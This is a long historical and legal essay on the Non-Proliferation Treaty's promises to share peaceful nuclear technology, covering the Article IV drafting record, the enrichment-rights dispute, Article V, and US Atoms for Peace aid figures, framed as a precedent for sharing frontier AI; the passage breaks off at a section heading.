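# The peaceful-uses promise of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for sharing AI

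## Nuclear technology, the treaty and the exchange it contains

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. States began signing it in 1968, and it came into force in 1970. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts 191 parties, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The legal effect of that announcement is still disputed. The treaty recognises five parties (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) as nuclear-weapon states. All the others are non-nuclear-weapon states and have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons.

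Under the treaty, countries with nuclear technology also agreed to share its civilian uses, from power stations to cancer treatment, with countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Suppliers and recipients have argued since the 1960s over how much sharing the treaty requires and whether the suppliers have done it.

People who write about artificial intelligence cite the treaty because AI suppliers face roughly the situation that nuclear suppliers faced in the 1960s. A few companies in a few countries build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Other governments want those models for their industries, hospitals and armed forces, but they also fear what a rival or a criminal might do with them. The suppliers worry that wide access will put dangerous capabilities into careless or hostile hands. The states that held nuclear technology chose an access-for-restraint deal, in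 which the supplier shares the benefits of a technology and the recipient forgoes its dangerous uses or accepts limits on them. Some proposals for AI copy that form, and how far the nuclear precedent supports them depends on how well the nuclear suppliers kept the deal.

### Why civilian and military programmes overlap

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons both get their energy from fission, the splitting of very heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. A reactor keeps this reaction steady and draws off the heat, while a bomb lets it multiply in an instant. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so any nuclear power or weapons programme begins with it.

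Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need about 3 to 5 per cent, and weapon designers prefer around 90. The same machinery can enrich uranium for either purpose, with no technical boundary between them. A plant that has enriched uranium to reactor grade has already done most of the separation work that weapon grade requires.

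Reprocessing also produces material that can go into either reactor fuel or a bomb. While a reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and separates out the plutonium.

A power reactor alone is therefore less worrying than the plants that enrich or reprocess its fuel. A joint study by the US and Russian academies of sciences, published by the National Academies, concluded that the danger comes from states building their own such plants to secure their fuel supply. These plants also enable a state to make material that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, classes as directly usable in a nuclear explosive. For uranium, that means enrichment to 20 per cent or more. Research reactors, the small reactors used by universities and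 laboratories, also raise concern because many early ones ran on highly enriched uranium.

Much of nuclear technology raises no such problem. Hospitals use radiation against tumours, and farm services use it to preserve food. Goodman (2026) points out in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* that 31 countries currently run nuclear power stations, while these other applications are found nearly everywhere. A supplier can thus share radiotherapy generously but refuse to share enrichment technology, and the two sides can cite the same record for opposite conclusions.

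American officials understood the overlap before any other country had a bomb. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), a board of consultants to the US State Department wrote that peaceful and military development were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". If nations merely promised not to make bombs, the board reasoned, the only assurance would be their good faith. Each would suspect its neighbours, and that suspicion would itself be a reason to start a secret programme. The board did not think inspection alone would be enough while governments ran their own plants. It cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant of the type then in use would need 300 inspectors, and it doubted that able people would want such dreary work. It proposed an international authority that would take the dangerous activities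 out of national hands.

### From the 1953 speech to the treaty

The Truman administration took a version of this idea to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan. Bunn (2003) recounts in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that the Soviet Union, which was already seeking its own bomb, rejected the plan, and that the US Congress passed a law in 1946 to keep nuclear technology secret from other countries.

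Nuclear secrecy did not last long. By the time President Eisenhower addressed the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, the Soviet Union had tested several weapons, and he told the delegates that the knowledge "will eventually be shared by others, possibly all others". His speech, *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953), proposed that governments with nuclear material contribute some of it to a common stock under an international agency, which would allocate it to medicine, agriculture and electricity for regions short of power. He said an advantage of the plan was that it could begin without agreement on a worldwide system of inspection. The American programme of civilian nuclear sharing that followed was also called Atoms for Peace.

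The IAEA grew out of this proposal, though in a different form. The United Nations approved its creation in October 1956, and it began work the following year (Milestone Documents, *Dwight D. Eisenhower*). *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (Davenport, 2022), a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, notes that the United States dropped the idea of a common stock during the negotiations. The prospect of sharing nuclear technology had also persuaded the negotiators that someone must check where it went, so they gave the agency the tasks of promoting peaceful uses and applying safeguards, the inspections and accounts that show whether nuclear material has gone missing. Promotion began first. The agency hired its first inspector two years after its founding and carried out its first inspection in 1962. Developing states nevertheless suspected, even before the treaty, that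 safeguards were a way for the great powers to limit access to the technology.

The treaty began as a proposed ban on spreading nuclear weapons, with nothing offered in return. A 1961 UN resolution proposed by Ireland called on states with nuclear weapons not to hand them over and on other states not to make or receive them. In 1962 the United States gave the Soviet Union a simple draft along those lines. For several years the two argued mainly about American weapons in West Germany and a plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet. Once they had settled that, they had to persuade the states that would be forgoing nuclear weapons. According to Bunn, the draft for those states included a ban and inspections, but also offered help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and future negotiations on disarmament.

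India took an active part in the treaty talks but refused to join, because China had the bomb and India wanted to keep the option of building one. Pakistan stayed out because India did, and Israel stayed out too. Several West European governments signed but waited to ratify until they knew how intrusive the inspections would be. France and China, which had taken no part in the negotiations, joined later as nuclear-weapon states. The treaty was originally due to run for 25 years, but in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. After that, recipients that felt they had received too little could no longer threaten to let it lapse. They could still complain at the Review Conference, normally held every five years to examine how the treaty is working, or withdraw on three months' notice.

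### Who gave up what

Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Under Article VI, all parties, including the nuclear-weapon states, undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but the treaty sets no date by which the nuclear-weapon states must disarm.

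Non-nuclear-weapon states gave up much more. Article II bars them from making or receiving nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive, and from seeking help to make them. Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. It also bars every party from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material.

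Diplomats group these duties into three pillars: non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful uses. The treaty does not use the word "pillar", but the grouping is now standard, and the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) uses it to describe the draft that the parties failed to agree on this May. That was the third Review Conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome. *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank BASIC, attributes the latest failure largely to a dispute over how to describe Iran's obligations. It also describes a deeper grievance among non-nuclear-weapon states, which renounced the bomb in exchange for peaceful technology and disarmament and see little progress on disarmament.

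The pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons is also easier to check than the duty to share. A state joining at the outset had to begin negotiating its safeguards agreement within 180 days and bring it into force within eighteen months of starting, after which inspectors visited. The duty to share has no deadline, required quantity or inspectorate. Only the parties can question whether a supplier has done enough, and they do so at a Review Conference where every government has its own position to defend.

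### Three promises about peaceful uses

The peaceful-uses pillar, based mainly on Article IV, contains three promises that are easy to confuse. They bind different states and require different evidence.

**Not to obstruct.** Nothing in the treaty may affect the right of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they respect the ban on weapons. Article III also requires inspectors to avoid hampering economic development or nuclear trade. Goodman, who spent thirty years on nuclear policy at the US State Department, stresses that the treaty recognises this right rather than granting it, since states already had it as sovereigns. If he is correct, a supplier that only leaves another state's reactor programme alone has given that state nothing in return for its restraint, and anything given in return has to come from the other two promises. BASIC's commentary, by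 contrast, calls peaceful use a granted right and counts it as half of what non-nuclear-weapon states received. What counts as obstruction is also disputed. Iran maintains that sanctions on its programme and attacks on its nuclear facilities violate its rights under the treaty. Goodman answers that the right covers only programmes that keep to the treaty's prohibitions and inspection rules, and that the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations.

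All parties to the treaty agree to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Many developing countries take this to cover every stage of fuel-making, including enrichment and reprocessing. Suppliers reply that the clause creates no right to any particular technology and does not require anyone to sell.

Parties "in a position to do so" are to help further develop peaceful uses of nuclear technology, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined the treaty, and with regard to the needs of developing regions. Of the treaty's peaceful-uses promises, this one comes closest to aid. It binds only parties able to give, sets no amount, and lets them contribute directly or through a body such as the IAEA.

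A country may run its reactors undisturbed but never receive any assistance, or it may receive training and medical equipment for decades while every supplier refuses to supply it with an enrichment plant. Evidence of generous aid does not rebut a complaint about refused technology, though suppliers' representatives sometimes cite it as if it did.

### Three ways a promise can fail

The plainest failure is a broken promise, where a party commits to something definite and does the opposite. The clearest cases lie outside Article IV. Bunn reports that at the 2000 Review Conference the United States committed itself to preserving and strengthening the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. The next administration withdrew from it. Bunn also faults the United States over the treaty banning nuclear tests, which it promised in 1995 to negotiate and which the Senate declined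 to ratify in 1999. This charge is weaker, because the United States did negotiate and sign the treaty. The stronger complaint is that it later endorsed prompt ratification but did not ratify. Recipients have broken promises as well. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had hidden an enrichment programme. Iraq had also tried to use highly enriched uranium for weapons, though France and the Soviet Union had supplied it for research reactors.

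Suppliers can also narrow a promise by adding conditions after the recipient has accepted it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of exporting states that agrees common conditions for nuclear sales, formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Its guidelines go beyond what the treaty requires and are strictest on enrichment and reprocessing. Recipients object that they gave up weapons on one set of terms and then had to trade on another, which the sellers had written among themselves. It probably added to the grievance that India was outside the treaty, while the tighter rules also applied to states that had joined and complied. Suppliers argue that the controls make sales possible, since exporters trade more readily when they trust that their goods will stay in civilian use. Goodman adds that there is little empirical evidence of any real infringement. Both positions can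 be sincere, and choosing between them means deciding which conditions a state signing in 1968 should have expected.

Suppliers can also keep a promise in form that turns out to be worth little, as happened with Article V of the treaty. In the 1960s most governments thought that nuclear explosions might one day be used to dig canals and do other heavy engineering. Because non-nuclear-weapon states were about to renounce nuclear explosives, the nuclear-weapon states agreed to make the benefits available to them at the lowest possible charge, excluding research costs. *Understanding the Text of the Treaty*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains that demand never came because the cost of cleaning up the radioactivity made conventional explosives the better choice. The norm against testing has since become so strong that any nuclear explosion, whatever its stated purpose,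 is considered a violation. No supplier refused a request or attached a new condition, yet recipients had permanently given up the right to make nuclear explosives and received nothing of value under this article in return. India, which had not joined the treaty and so had not given up that right, cited the article to justify its 1974 test.

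## What the treaty text and its negotiating record promise

Non-nuclear-weapon states asked for Article IV, and the United States and the Soviet Union wrote it. The two superpowers jointly chaired the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated most of the treaty, and gave it identical drafts. The UN General Assembly made the last changes in the spring of 1968. Shaker's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980) follows the wording through each stage. Shaker had served in Egypt's delegation in Geneva and sympathizes with the recipients, but he reports the suppliers' objections in detail. A drafting history like his is good evidence of what the suppliers promised and declined to promise, but not of whether anyone later supplied reactors or paid for training.

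In August 1966 the United States raised the subject of nuclear explosions for civil engineering, which it wanted to reserve for the nuclear-weapon states. Other delegations wondered what else those states would reserve for themselves. They also feared that inspectors would spy on their industries and that they would depend on the nuclear powers for reactor fuel. These concerns led to demand for an article on peaceful uses. Mexico's delegate suggested one in March 1967, taking the idea from the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. The superpowers added an article to their drafts that August, though it was much thinner than the one that states eventually signed.

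### Article IV phrase by phrase

The first paragraph contains the promise not to obstruct. It protects an "inalienable right" to develop "research, production and use" of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, so no party may cite the ban on weapons to forbid another's civilian programme. At the 1968 Conference of Non-Nuclear-Weapon States, held in Geneva soon after the treaty opened for signature, a Romanian delegate described the right as part of national sovereignty, much as Goodman does. The negotiators never defined "peaceful", and West Germany complained at the conference that the wording was not explicit enough.

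States must exercise this right "in conformity with" Articles I and II, which ban the transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives. Brazil twice proposed an amendment that would have let every party develop nuclear explosives for civil use, but the amendment failed both times. The condition therefore excludes at least nuclear explosives, whatever their purpose. The original condition does not mention Article III, on inspections, but the parties added that article when they restated the condition at their 2000 Review Conference.

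The second paragraph contains the duties to share. In the 1967 draft, parties merely had a right to take part in an exchange of information. Nigeria's delegate objected that participation presupposes a dialogue, so the right meant little unless the states holding the technology had to take part as well. He proposed that parties "undertake to facilitate" the exchange. The United States at first thought the change unnecessary, then accepted it in May 1968, when its delegate described the new wording as "a commitment to action by nuclear Powers" and by others able to contribute. I know of no stronger supplier statement

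 than this one in the negotiating record, and recipients can fairly cite it when a sale falls through. The duty is still a general one, to make exchange easier. A buyer cannot derive from it which supplier must sell it what.

Other states broadened the exchange the treaty called for. Mexico had technological information added to scientific information, and Italy had "equipment" and "materials" added. Italy had little hydroelectric power left to develop, imported coal and oil, and was building reactors that ran on enriched uranium, most of it from the United States. In August 1967 its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had proposed that the nuclear-weapon states transfer set amounts of fissile material to the other states at a reduced price. Shaker reports that delegates praised the plan highly but never seriously examined it. No other proposal in the talks he describes came as close to setting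 a quantity and price for sharing.

The treaty calls for the "fullest possible" exchange, and suppliers stress "possible" while recipients stress "fullest". Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told senators that parties would have to co-operate only as far as they were in a position to, and that reciprocity might be a factor. Canada understood the clause to call for joint efforts with divided responsibilities, not unlimited gifts.

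The clause closest to a promise of aid was weakened the most in drafting. Mexico proposed that parties able to do so should "have the duty to contribute, according to their ability". Canada worried that this would oblige suppliers to meet every request, Britain feared that some countries would expect to get for free what others had worked hard to produce, and the United States thought the duty too broad. The superpowers settled on wording that parties "in a position to do so" shall "co-operate in contributing", which Shaker and the American scholar Mason Willrich both consider weaker than a plain duty to contribute. Chile then had a reference to the needs of developing areas added, arguing that without it the countries that already had the most would get even more.

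Nobody drew up a list of the states "in a position" to help. The Soviet delegate took the phrase to mean the most advanced states, especially the nuclear powers. But how advanced a country is depends on which country it is compared with, and even among the sixteen governments in the suppliers' group at the end of the 1970s, Shaker counts only four that were self-sufficient in nuclear technology and materials. The US Atomic Energy Commission told the Senate that Article IV would not compel the country to start costly new programmes or meet all requests, and that Washington would keep deciding case by case.

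Article IV sets no quantity, deadline, price or remedy. A party may withdraw from the treaty only over "extraordinary events" that have jeopardised its supreme interests, and receiving less aid than it hoped for would hardly qualify. Even Mexico's delegate, arguing for the stronger text, conceded that its practical value would depend on the will of the nuclear powers. A supplier that could help and gave nothing to anyone would clearly be in breach, but under this wording it is very hard to show a breach by a supplier that gives some help and refuses a particular sale because it fears a weapons programme.

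### Whether the right covers enrichment and reprocessing

The parties often conflate two claims. One is that a non-nuclear-weapon state may build its own plant to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The other is that someone must sell it the technology.

Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, mainly attacked the claim about sales in his address to the 2005 Review Conference. Ford (2005), in *NPT Article IV*, reads the words "fullest possible" as an admission that co-operation may have limits. He argues that no party must co-operate with any given state or provide any particular technology. He adds that Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to assist anyone in acquiring weapons, so they must withhold help that would encourage proliferation. He also argues that the preamble promises the "benefits" of nuclear technology, which a state can have by buying fuel, without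 owning the plant that makes it. He says the treaty does not address whether a state that complies with it has a right to the whole fuel cycle, meaning all the steps from mining uranium to treating spent fuel.

The drafting history supports him on sales. At the 1968 conference, Switzerland asked for effective access to secret technology, particularly uranium enrichment, and Spain complained that withholding such information went against the spirit of Article IV. The conference only invited the nuclear-weapon states to advise the IAEA from time to time on what they might declassify. Governments deciding whether to ratify could see that the suppliers were keeping enrichment technology to themselves.

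The General Assembly described the treaty's benefits more generously when it commended the treaty to governments in June 1968. Its resolution declared that signatories would be able to acquire "equipment for the processing, use and production of nuclear material for peaceful purposes". Such a resolution does not amend a treaty, and this one names no seller. But the Assembly added the passage to satisfy Italy and other states worried about supply, so governments had reason to rely on it.

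Henry Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, goes further than Ford and denies that the right extends to every such plant. In *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2010), he argues that the right covers only peaceful activities that conform to Articles I and II, and that conformity implies accepting safeguards, which exist to prevent diversion to weapons. At plants that make nuclear fuel, he says, inspectors cannot detect a diversion early enough for anyone to stop it, and the IAEA routinely loses count of many bombs' worth of material a year. He concludes that an activity inspectors cannot effectively safeguard should not count as peaceful. He also argues that if the treaty protects the benefits of nuclear energy, it should not protect plants that lose money.

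The premise about detection is serious and would be a good reason to write a stricter treaty, but it has less support in the treaty that states signed. Article III requires a non-nuclear-weapon state to accept inspections, and a state that accepts them all has met that duty even if the inspectors are slow. Article IV contains no test of profitability. Sokolski also acknowledges that most foreign ministries take the broader view, including those of Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil, South Africa, Iran and the United States. This concession damages his argument because the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation take into account what the parties have agreed in practice.

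The broad reading starts from the word "production" in Article IV, which makes no exception for enrichment or reprocessing. The negotiators knew about both but excluded only explosives, and Shaker concludes that the treaty seems to rule out no other area of peaceful nuclear energy. Defenders of this reading can also cite the United States, which reassured its allies about what the treaty left open to them by explaining that it dealt only with what it prohibited. Under that rule of interpretation, a state may enrich uranium under inspection because no article forbids it.

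Early practice points the same way. On 4 March 1970, the day before the treaty came into force, West Germany and the Netherlands signed an agreement with Britain to develop enrichment by gas centrifuge, a machine that separates uranium atoms by spinning them at high speed. West Germany and the Netherlands were non-nuclear-weapon states that had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it. In 1978 a special session of the General Assembly declared that countries should respect each other's fuel-cycle choices.

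Developing states also rely on the preamble, which affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, including by-products of weapons development, should be available to all parties. Shaker gives isotope separation and plutonium extraction, which came out of the bomb programmes, as examples of such by-products. But he judges that the preamble's promise entails no binding commitment. Switzerland and Nigeria tried and failed to move the promise into the body of the treaty, where it would have bound the suppliers.

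The best reply to the broad reading is that Article IV does not protect a plant that exists to make a bomb. The dispute then becomes one about evidence of the plant's purpose, as it has with Iran. Ford listed signs that a civilian programme may be a cover, such as undeclared facilities, purchases through front companies, and a programme far better suited to making weapons than to generating power. He named Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as states that had sought enrichment or reprocessing to support weapons work.

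The treaty's text and drafting record together allow a state that complies with the treaty to build and run its own inspected enrichment plant, but they do not require any other state to sell it one. This reading is compatible with Ford's statement, but not with Sokolski's argument or the full claim of the Non-Aligned Movement, the grouping of mostly developing states outside the Cold War blocs. In Havana in 1979, the movement reaffirmed each country's right to develop its own programme, which has good support in the text. It also called for free access to nuclear technology, which suppliers had refused to promise in writing.

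### How far the treaty was a bargain

Writers on the treaty often call its exchange of restraint for benefits a "grand bargain", and the negotiating record partly supports that description. In 1965 the General Assembly set five principles for the talks, including an acceptable balance of obligations between the nuclear and non-nuclear powers. According to Shaker, the non-nuclear-weapon states saw the freedom to use nuclear energy as the most tangible return for renouncing nuclear weapons. He describes Articles IV, V and VI, along with a Security Council resolution on security guarantees, as compensation for the treaty's unequal treatment of the two groups.

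However, much of what those states asked for was protection from loss. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, told his parliament in April 1967 that the country would accept nothing that hindered the peaceful use of nuclear energy, because its future as a modern industrial state depended on it. This was a condition for giving up the bomb, but a government can insist that a ban not harm its industry without seeing its acceptance of the ban as part of an exchange.

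Governments could also get help without joining. Under Article IV, parties are to assist "especially" the non-nuclear-weapon states that belong to the treaty, which implies that others may benefit too. When a senator asked whether the treaty distinguished between signatories and others in nuclear co-operation, Secretary of State William Rogers said he did not think it did. At the 1968 conference Pakistan proposed, apparently with India in mind, that states deny nuclear assistance to any country that had neither signed the treaty nor otherwise renounced nuclear weapons. Several delegations objected, and the conference removed the restriction. The Soviet delegate suggested that members would enjoy more confidence, and after 1975 the United States began to favour parties when it allocated some of its aid. But when governments were first deciding whether to sign, the material advantage of membership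 was small and uncertain.

India wanted civilian nuclear technology as much as any developing country did, but India and Pakistan refused to join the treaty because, for them, the offer of peaceful benefits did not outweigh the threat from a neighbor. Italy and West Germany had the protection of an alliance and less need for a bomb of their own, so they could concentrate in the talks on fuel and industry.

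It is much harder to say what would have happened if the suppliers had refused Article IV. Diplomats have reason to exaggerate the value of a concession while negotiating over it, so their speeches show that they wanted the sharing, not that their states would have stayed out without it. The most likely explanation is that most states joined because they did not need the bomb or feared that their neighbours would get it, and that Article IV made joining easier to defend at home. "Bargain" fairly describes how the parties drafted the text, but nothing in the treaty releases one side from its obligations if the other is late in meeting its own.

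### Article V and the explosions nobody used

The treaty's other sharing promise concerned peaceful nuclear explosions, which were still experimental. In 1949 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, boasted at the United Nations that his country would use nuclear explosions to irrigate deserts and cut through jungle. American physicists put similar ideas to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1956, and the commission set up a programme called Plowshare. Nuclear explosives were attractive because they were cheaper than conventional ones. In 1964 the commission quoted a charge of about $600,000 for a two-megaton nuclear explosive, and Shaker puts the price of the same force in conventional explosive at $200 million.

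Any nuclear device that could dig a harbour could also destroy a city, so the superpowers insisted that other states give up all nuclear explosives. In March 1967 the United States proposed principles for sharing the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, under which nuclear-weapon states would carry out explosions on request and keep control of the device. It wanted to settle the details in a separate agreement, and the August 1967 drafts of the treaty mentioned the subject only in the preamble. Mexico then drafted a full article, borrowing the American wording, and the superpowers adopted much of it in January 1968.

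Britain, which had no plans to develop the technology, objected that Mexico's text might oblige nuclear-weapon states to develop it for the benefit of others. In the final version, each party undertakes to "take appropriate measures" to ensure that "potential benefits" reach the non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined the treaty. This wording protected the suppliers if the benefits failed to appear.

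The 1963 test-ban treaty was already an obstacle, because it bars parties from setting off explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond their borders, and excavation blasts tend to do that. After the United States set off a 35-kiloton device in Nevada in December 1968, in an experiment called Schooner, monitoring stations in Canada detected the radioactivity. Digging canals and harbours, the uses that had excited governments, therefore required either a much cleaner explosive or a change to the test ban. American law was a further obstacle, because it allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to carry out research and demonstrations but not to provide a commercial service.

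Plowshare turned to freeing natural gas from rock deep underground, which released less radioactivity. Its budget fell from $13.7 million in 1970 to about $1 million in the 1977 fiscal year, by which time the work had practically stopped. American officials had concluded that conventional methods were better on economic, environmental and political grounds. The Soviet Union continued, and reported that it had put out a burning gas well, stimulated an oil field and created an underground gas store. It had told American experts in 1969 that it expected to supply such services abroad.

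Some recipients took the promise seriously. Egypt studied a plan to channel Mediterranean water into the Qattara Depression, a basin in its Western Desert, and generate electricity from the fall. A West German firm worked on the project. Madagascar was interested in building a harbour. At the 1975 Review Conference, few delegations would rule out an eventual benefit from peaceful explosions, although the United States had carried out none since 1973. Sokolski writes that no state ever applied for the explosions and no state offered them. The closest thing to an offer that Shaker's history records is an American project for a harbour in north-western Australia. When a senator asked in 1969 why a country that had not signed the treaty should be favoured in this way, Seaborg replied that the project was a research experiment.

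The suppliers thus formally kept Article V, since they had found almost no benefits worth sharing. The recipients had to take this largely on trust, because only the nuclear-weapon states could do the experiments. But the recipients' loss was smaller than it looked in 1968, because the United States worked for years on the civil engineering tool they had renounced and did not want it either.

Governments came to treat the benefit in Article V as worthless and dangerous, even though the treaty expressly mentions it, and Sokolski argues that they could come to read Article IV the same way on enrichment. The comparison fails because demand differs. Article V lapsed without a quarrel because no government wanted the service enough to ask for it, whereas Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have all built enrichment plants and regard them as lawful.

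## What Atoms for Peace delivered, from government archives

The United States made most of its gifts of civilian nuclear technology before the treaty existed. It awarded its last research-reactor grants in 1962 and ended its main government courses for foreign engineers in 1965, five years before the treaty came into force. The gifts therefore show what governments had already seen of nuclear sharing when they decided whether to sign, but not whether the United States kept its Article IV commitments. The declassified files are good enough to count much of this sharing.

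### From a common pool to separate agreements

In his 1953 address, Eisenhower proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, contribute nuclear material to an international "bank". He expected the first contributions to be small and left their ratios to private talks.

An international agency would have allocated the material, so no single supplier would have chosen the recipients. The bank's material would also have come from stockpiles used to make weapons. Davenport writes that Eisenhower saw the bank as a way to press the Soviet Union to give up enough material to limit its future arsenal.

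After the United States dropped the idea, the agency received occasional gifts. *Foreign Nuclear Energy Programs* (1975), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists them. Between 1960 and 1974 the United States gave the agency enriched uranium and plutonium worth about $713,000, most of which the agency passed on to member states. By mid-1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission had sold foreign customers about $1.16 billion of nuclear materials and services, more than 1,600 times as much.

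The sales and most of the aid went through "agreements for cooperation", which Washington negotiated mainly with one government at a time. The supplier chose its partner, set the terms and sent its own inspectors. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* forwarded a late 1960 progress report by the commission and the State Department to the National Security Council. By then, American inspectors were responsible for 62 facilities in 23 countries, which held more than 20,000 kilograms of uranium fuel and 365 tons of heavy water. (Heavy water slows neutrons so well that a reactor can run on natural uranium.) Officials had also briefed Eisenhower on American rights to take fuel back from a country that broke its agreement.

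Officials knew that this system weakened the agency, but in a progress report from about 1959, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, they expected no major change. A year later they were trying to steer some partners towards the agency. They let the agreements with Chile, Colombia, Lebanon and Pakistan expire, and renewed six others for only two years. But Lay's memorandum reserved direct agreements for countries with large joint programmes and for cases where there were political reasons to prefer them. This left the agency with the smaller partners and little money to serve them. Its goal for voluntary contributions in 1960 was $1.5 million. The United States gave $500,000, and officials did not expect all the other members together to give more than that.

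I would not call the missing pool a broken promise, because Eisenhower's proposal depended on other governments, and he offered to submit to Congress whatever plan they agreed on. But recipients had heard an offer of material from a common bank, and instead got it from a supplier that could attach conditions or end the supply.

### What the United States supplied

The figures below come from the 1975 audit and a second one, GAO's *Difficulties In Determining If Nuclear Training Of Foreigners Contributes To Weapons Proliferation* (1979). Dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

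| Supplied | Amount | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Research-reactor grants | $8.95 million to 26 countries | 1956–62 |
| Research-equipment grants | $2.7 million to 19 countries | to 1962 |
| Places at the Argonne and Oak Ridge reactor schools | 784 | 1955–65 |
| Foreign researchers at government laboratories | about 13,500 | 1955–77 |
| Technical libraries | 87, each with about 60,000 documents | 1954–68 |
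| Export-Import Bank loans for power projects | $2.10 billion for 42 projects in 11 countries | 1958–74 |
| Nuclear materials and services sold | $1.16 billion | to mid-1974 |

A reactor grant covered half the cost of the project, up to $350,000. The reactors ranged from a 10-kilowatt unit in Colombia to a 30-megawatt one in Sweden. Eleven of the 26 grants went to Western Europe, one went to Japan, and none went to an African country.

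Training reached further, and by the end of 1959 more than 2,500 people from 70 countries had taken or begun courses or on-the-job training with the Atomic Energy Commission and its contractors. The three schools in the table taught engineers how to design and run reactors, handle fuel and protect workers from radiation. GAO's 1979 audit lists 121 students from Japan and 73 from India at these schools, but only two from sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa, one from Nigeria and one from Rhodesia. Graduates of Argonne later headed the atomic energy commissions of Egypt and Pakistan, as well as South Africa's Atomic Energy Board and its uranium enrichment corporation.

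The United States also released much information. In 1955 it helped pay for a conference in Geneva where 1,428 delegates from 73 countries exchanged more than 1,000 papers, many containing material that governments had previously kept secret. Over the next decade, a few hundred foreigners studied enrichment or reprocessing at American government facilities. Officials did not think this reckless, because the courses used only unclassified material. The commission closed the schools in 1965 because universities and other countries now offered similar courses and foreign students were finding it harder to pay. GAO found that fear of weapons played no part in the decision.

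Assistance shifted from gifts to sales. Roughly 70 per cent of the $1.16 billion in materials and services dates from the four fiscal years after the treaty came into force, and customers bought mainly reactor fuel and enrichment work. The treaty's "fullest possible exchange" covers equipment and materials but does not require them to be free, so these sales are evidence that suppliers kept that promise. They are much weaker evidence that suppliers kept the promise to help developing regions, because a country needed credit and a market for the electricity before it could buy. The largest source of government money was the Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods. It charged 4.5 to 8 per cent interest, and its borrowers included West Germany, Italy and Japan.

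The auditors could not complete these accounts because no single agency kept financial records on all nuclear exports, nobody could break down the aid by agreement, and the government knew little about private lending. The totals are reliable for the programmes they cover, but they do not show whether a donated reactor ran well or sat idle.

### Cheap power for poor countries

Eisenhower told the General Assembly that peaceful atomic power was "no dream of the future" and that the capability was already proved. Seven years later, the officials whose report Lay circulated thought competitive nuclear power would be hard to achieve even in the United States. They had hoped to bring it to "high cost areas in friendly countries, especially in Europe" within five years, but now thought that unlikely. Coal and oil had become cheaper abroad, and utilities no longer felt much urgency.

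American officials were thinking mainly of Europe even when they were hopeful about Atoms for Peace. In 1958 they ranked a joint programme with Euratom, the atomic energy community of six West European states, alongside the founding of the IAEA. According to a progress report published by the Office of the Historian, the plan was to install a million kilowatts of American-type reactor capacity by 1963. The first call for projects produced a single qualifying proposal, a 150,000-kilowatt station in southern Italy. The programme eventually built three reactors, two in Italy and one in France.

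The main American attempt to give a poor country nuclear electricity was the Tarapur power station in India. The Agency for International Development, the US foreign aid agency, lent India about $72 million for it in 1963, and the Atomic Energy Commission let India defer payment for the fuel. According to GAO's 1975 audit, the aid agency financed no other nuclear power project. India received $76.3 million of the $83.3 million the agency spent on peaceful nuclear uses, which left about $7 million for all other recipients. Egypt asked for help with a power reactor in July 1974. The aid agency showed little interest in paying for the equipment but discussed paying for fuel, until Congress barred it from using that year's aid funds for nuclear power plants in Egypt and Israel.

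Economics explains much of this. A reactor that could not compete with coal in Illinois would have harmed a country short of capital. The first failure was therefore in the forecast of nuclear power's economics. Still, the United States had raised hopes of electricity among all the governments in the United Nations, and the delegates who later pressed for Article IV had watched most of the power reactors go to industrial countries.

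### What the suppliers wanted

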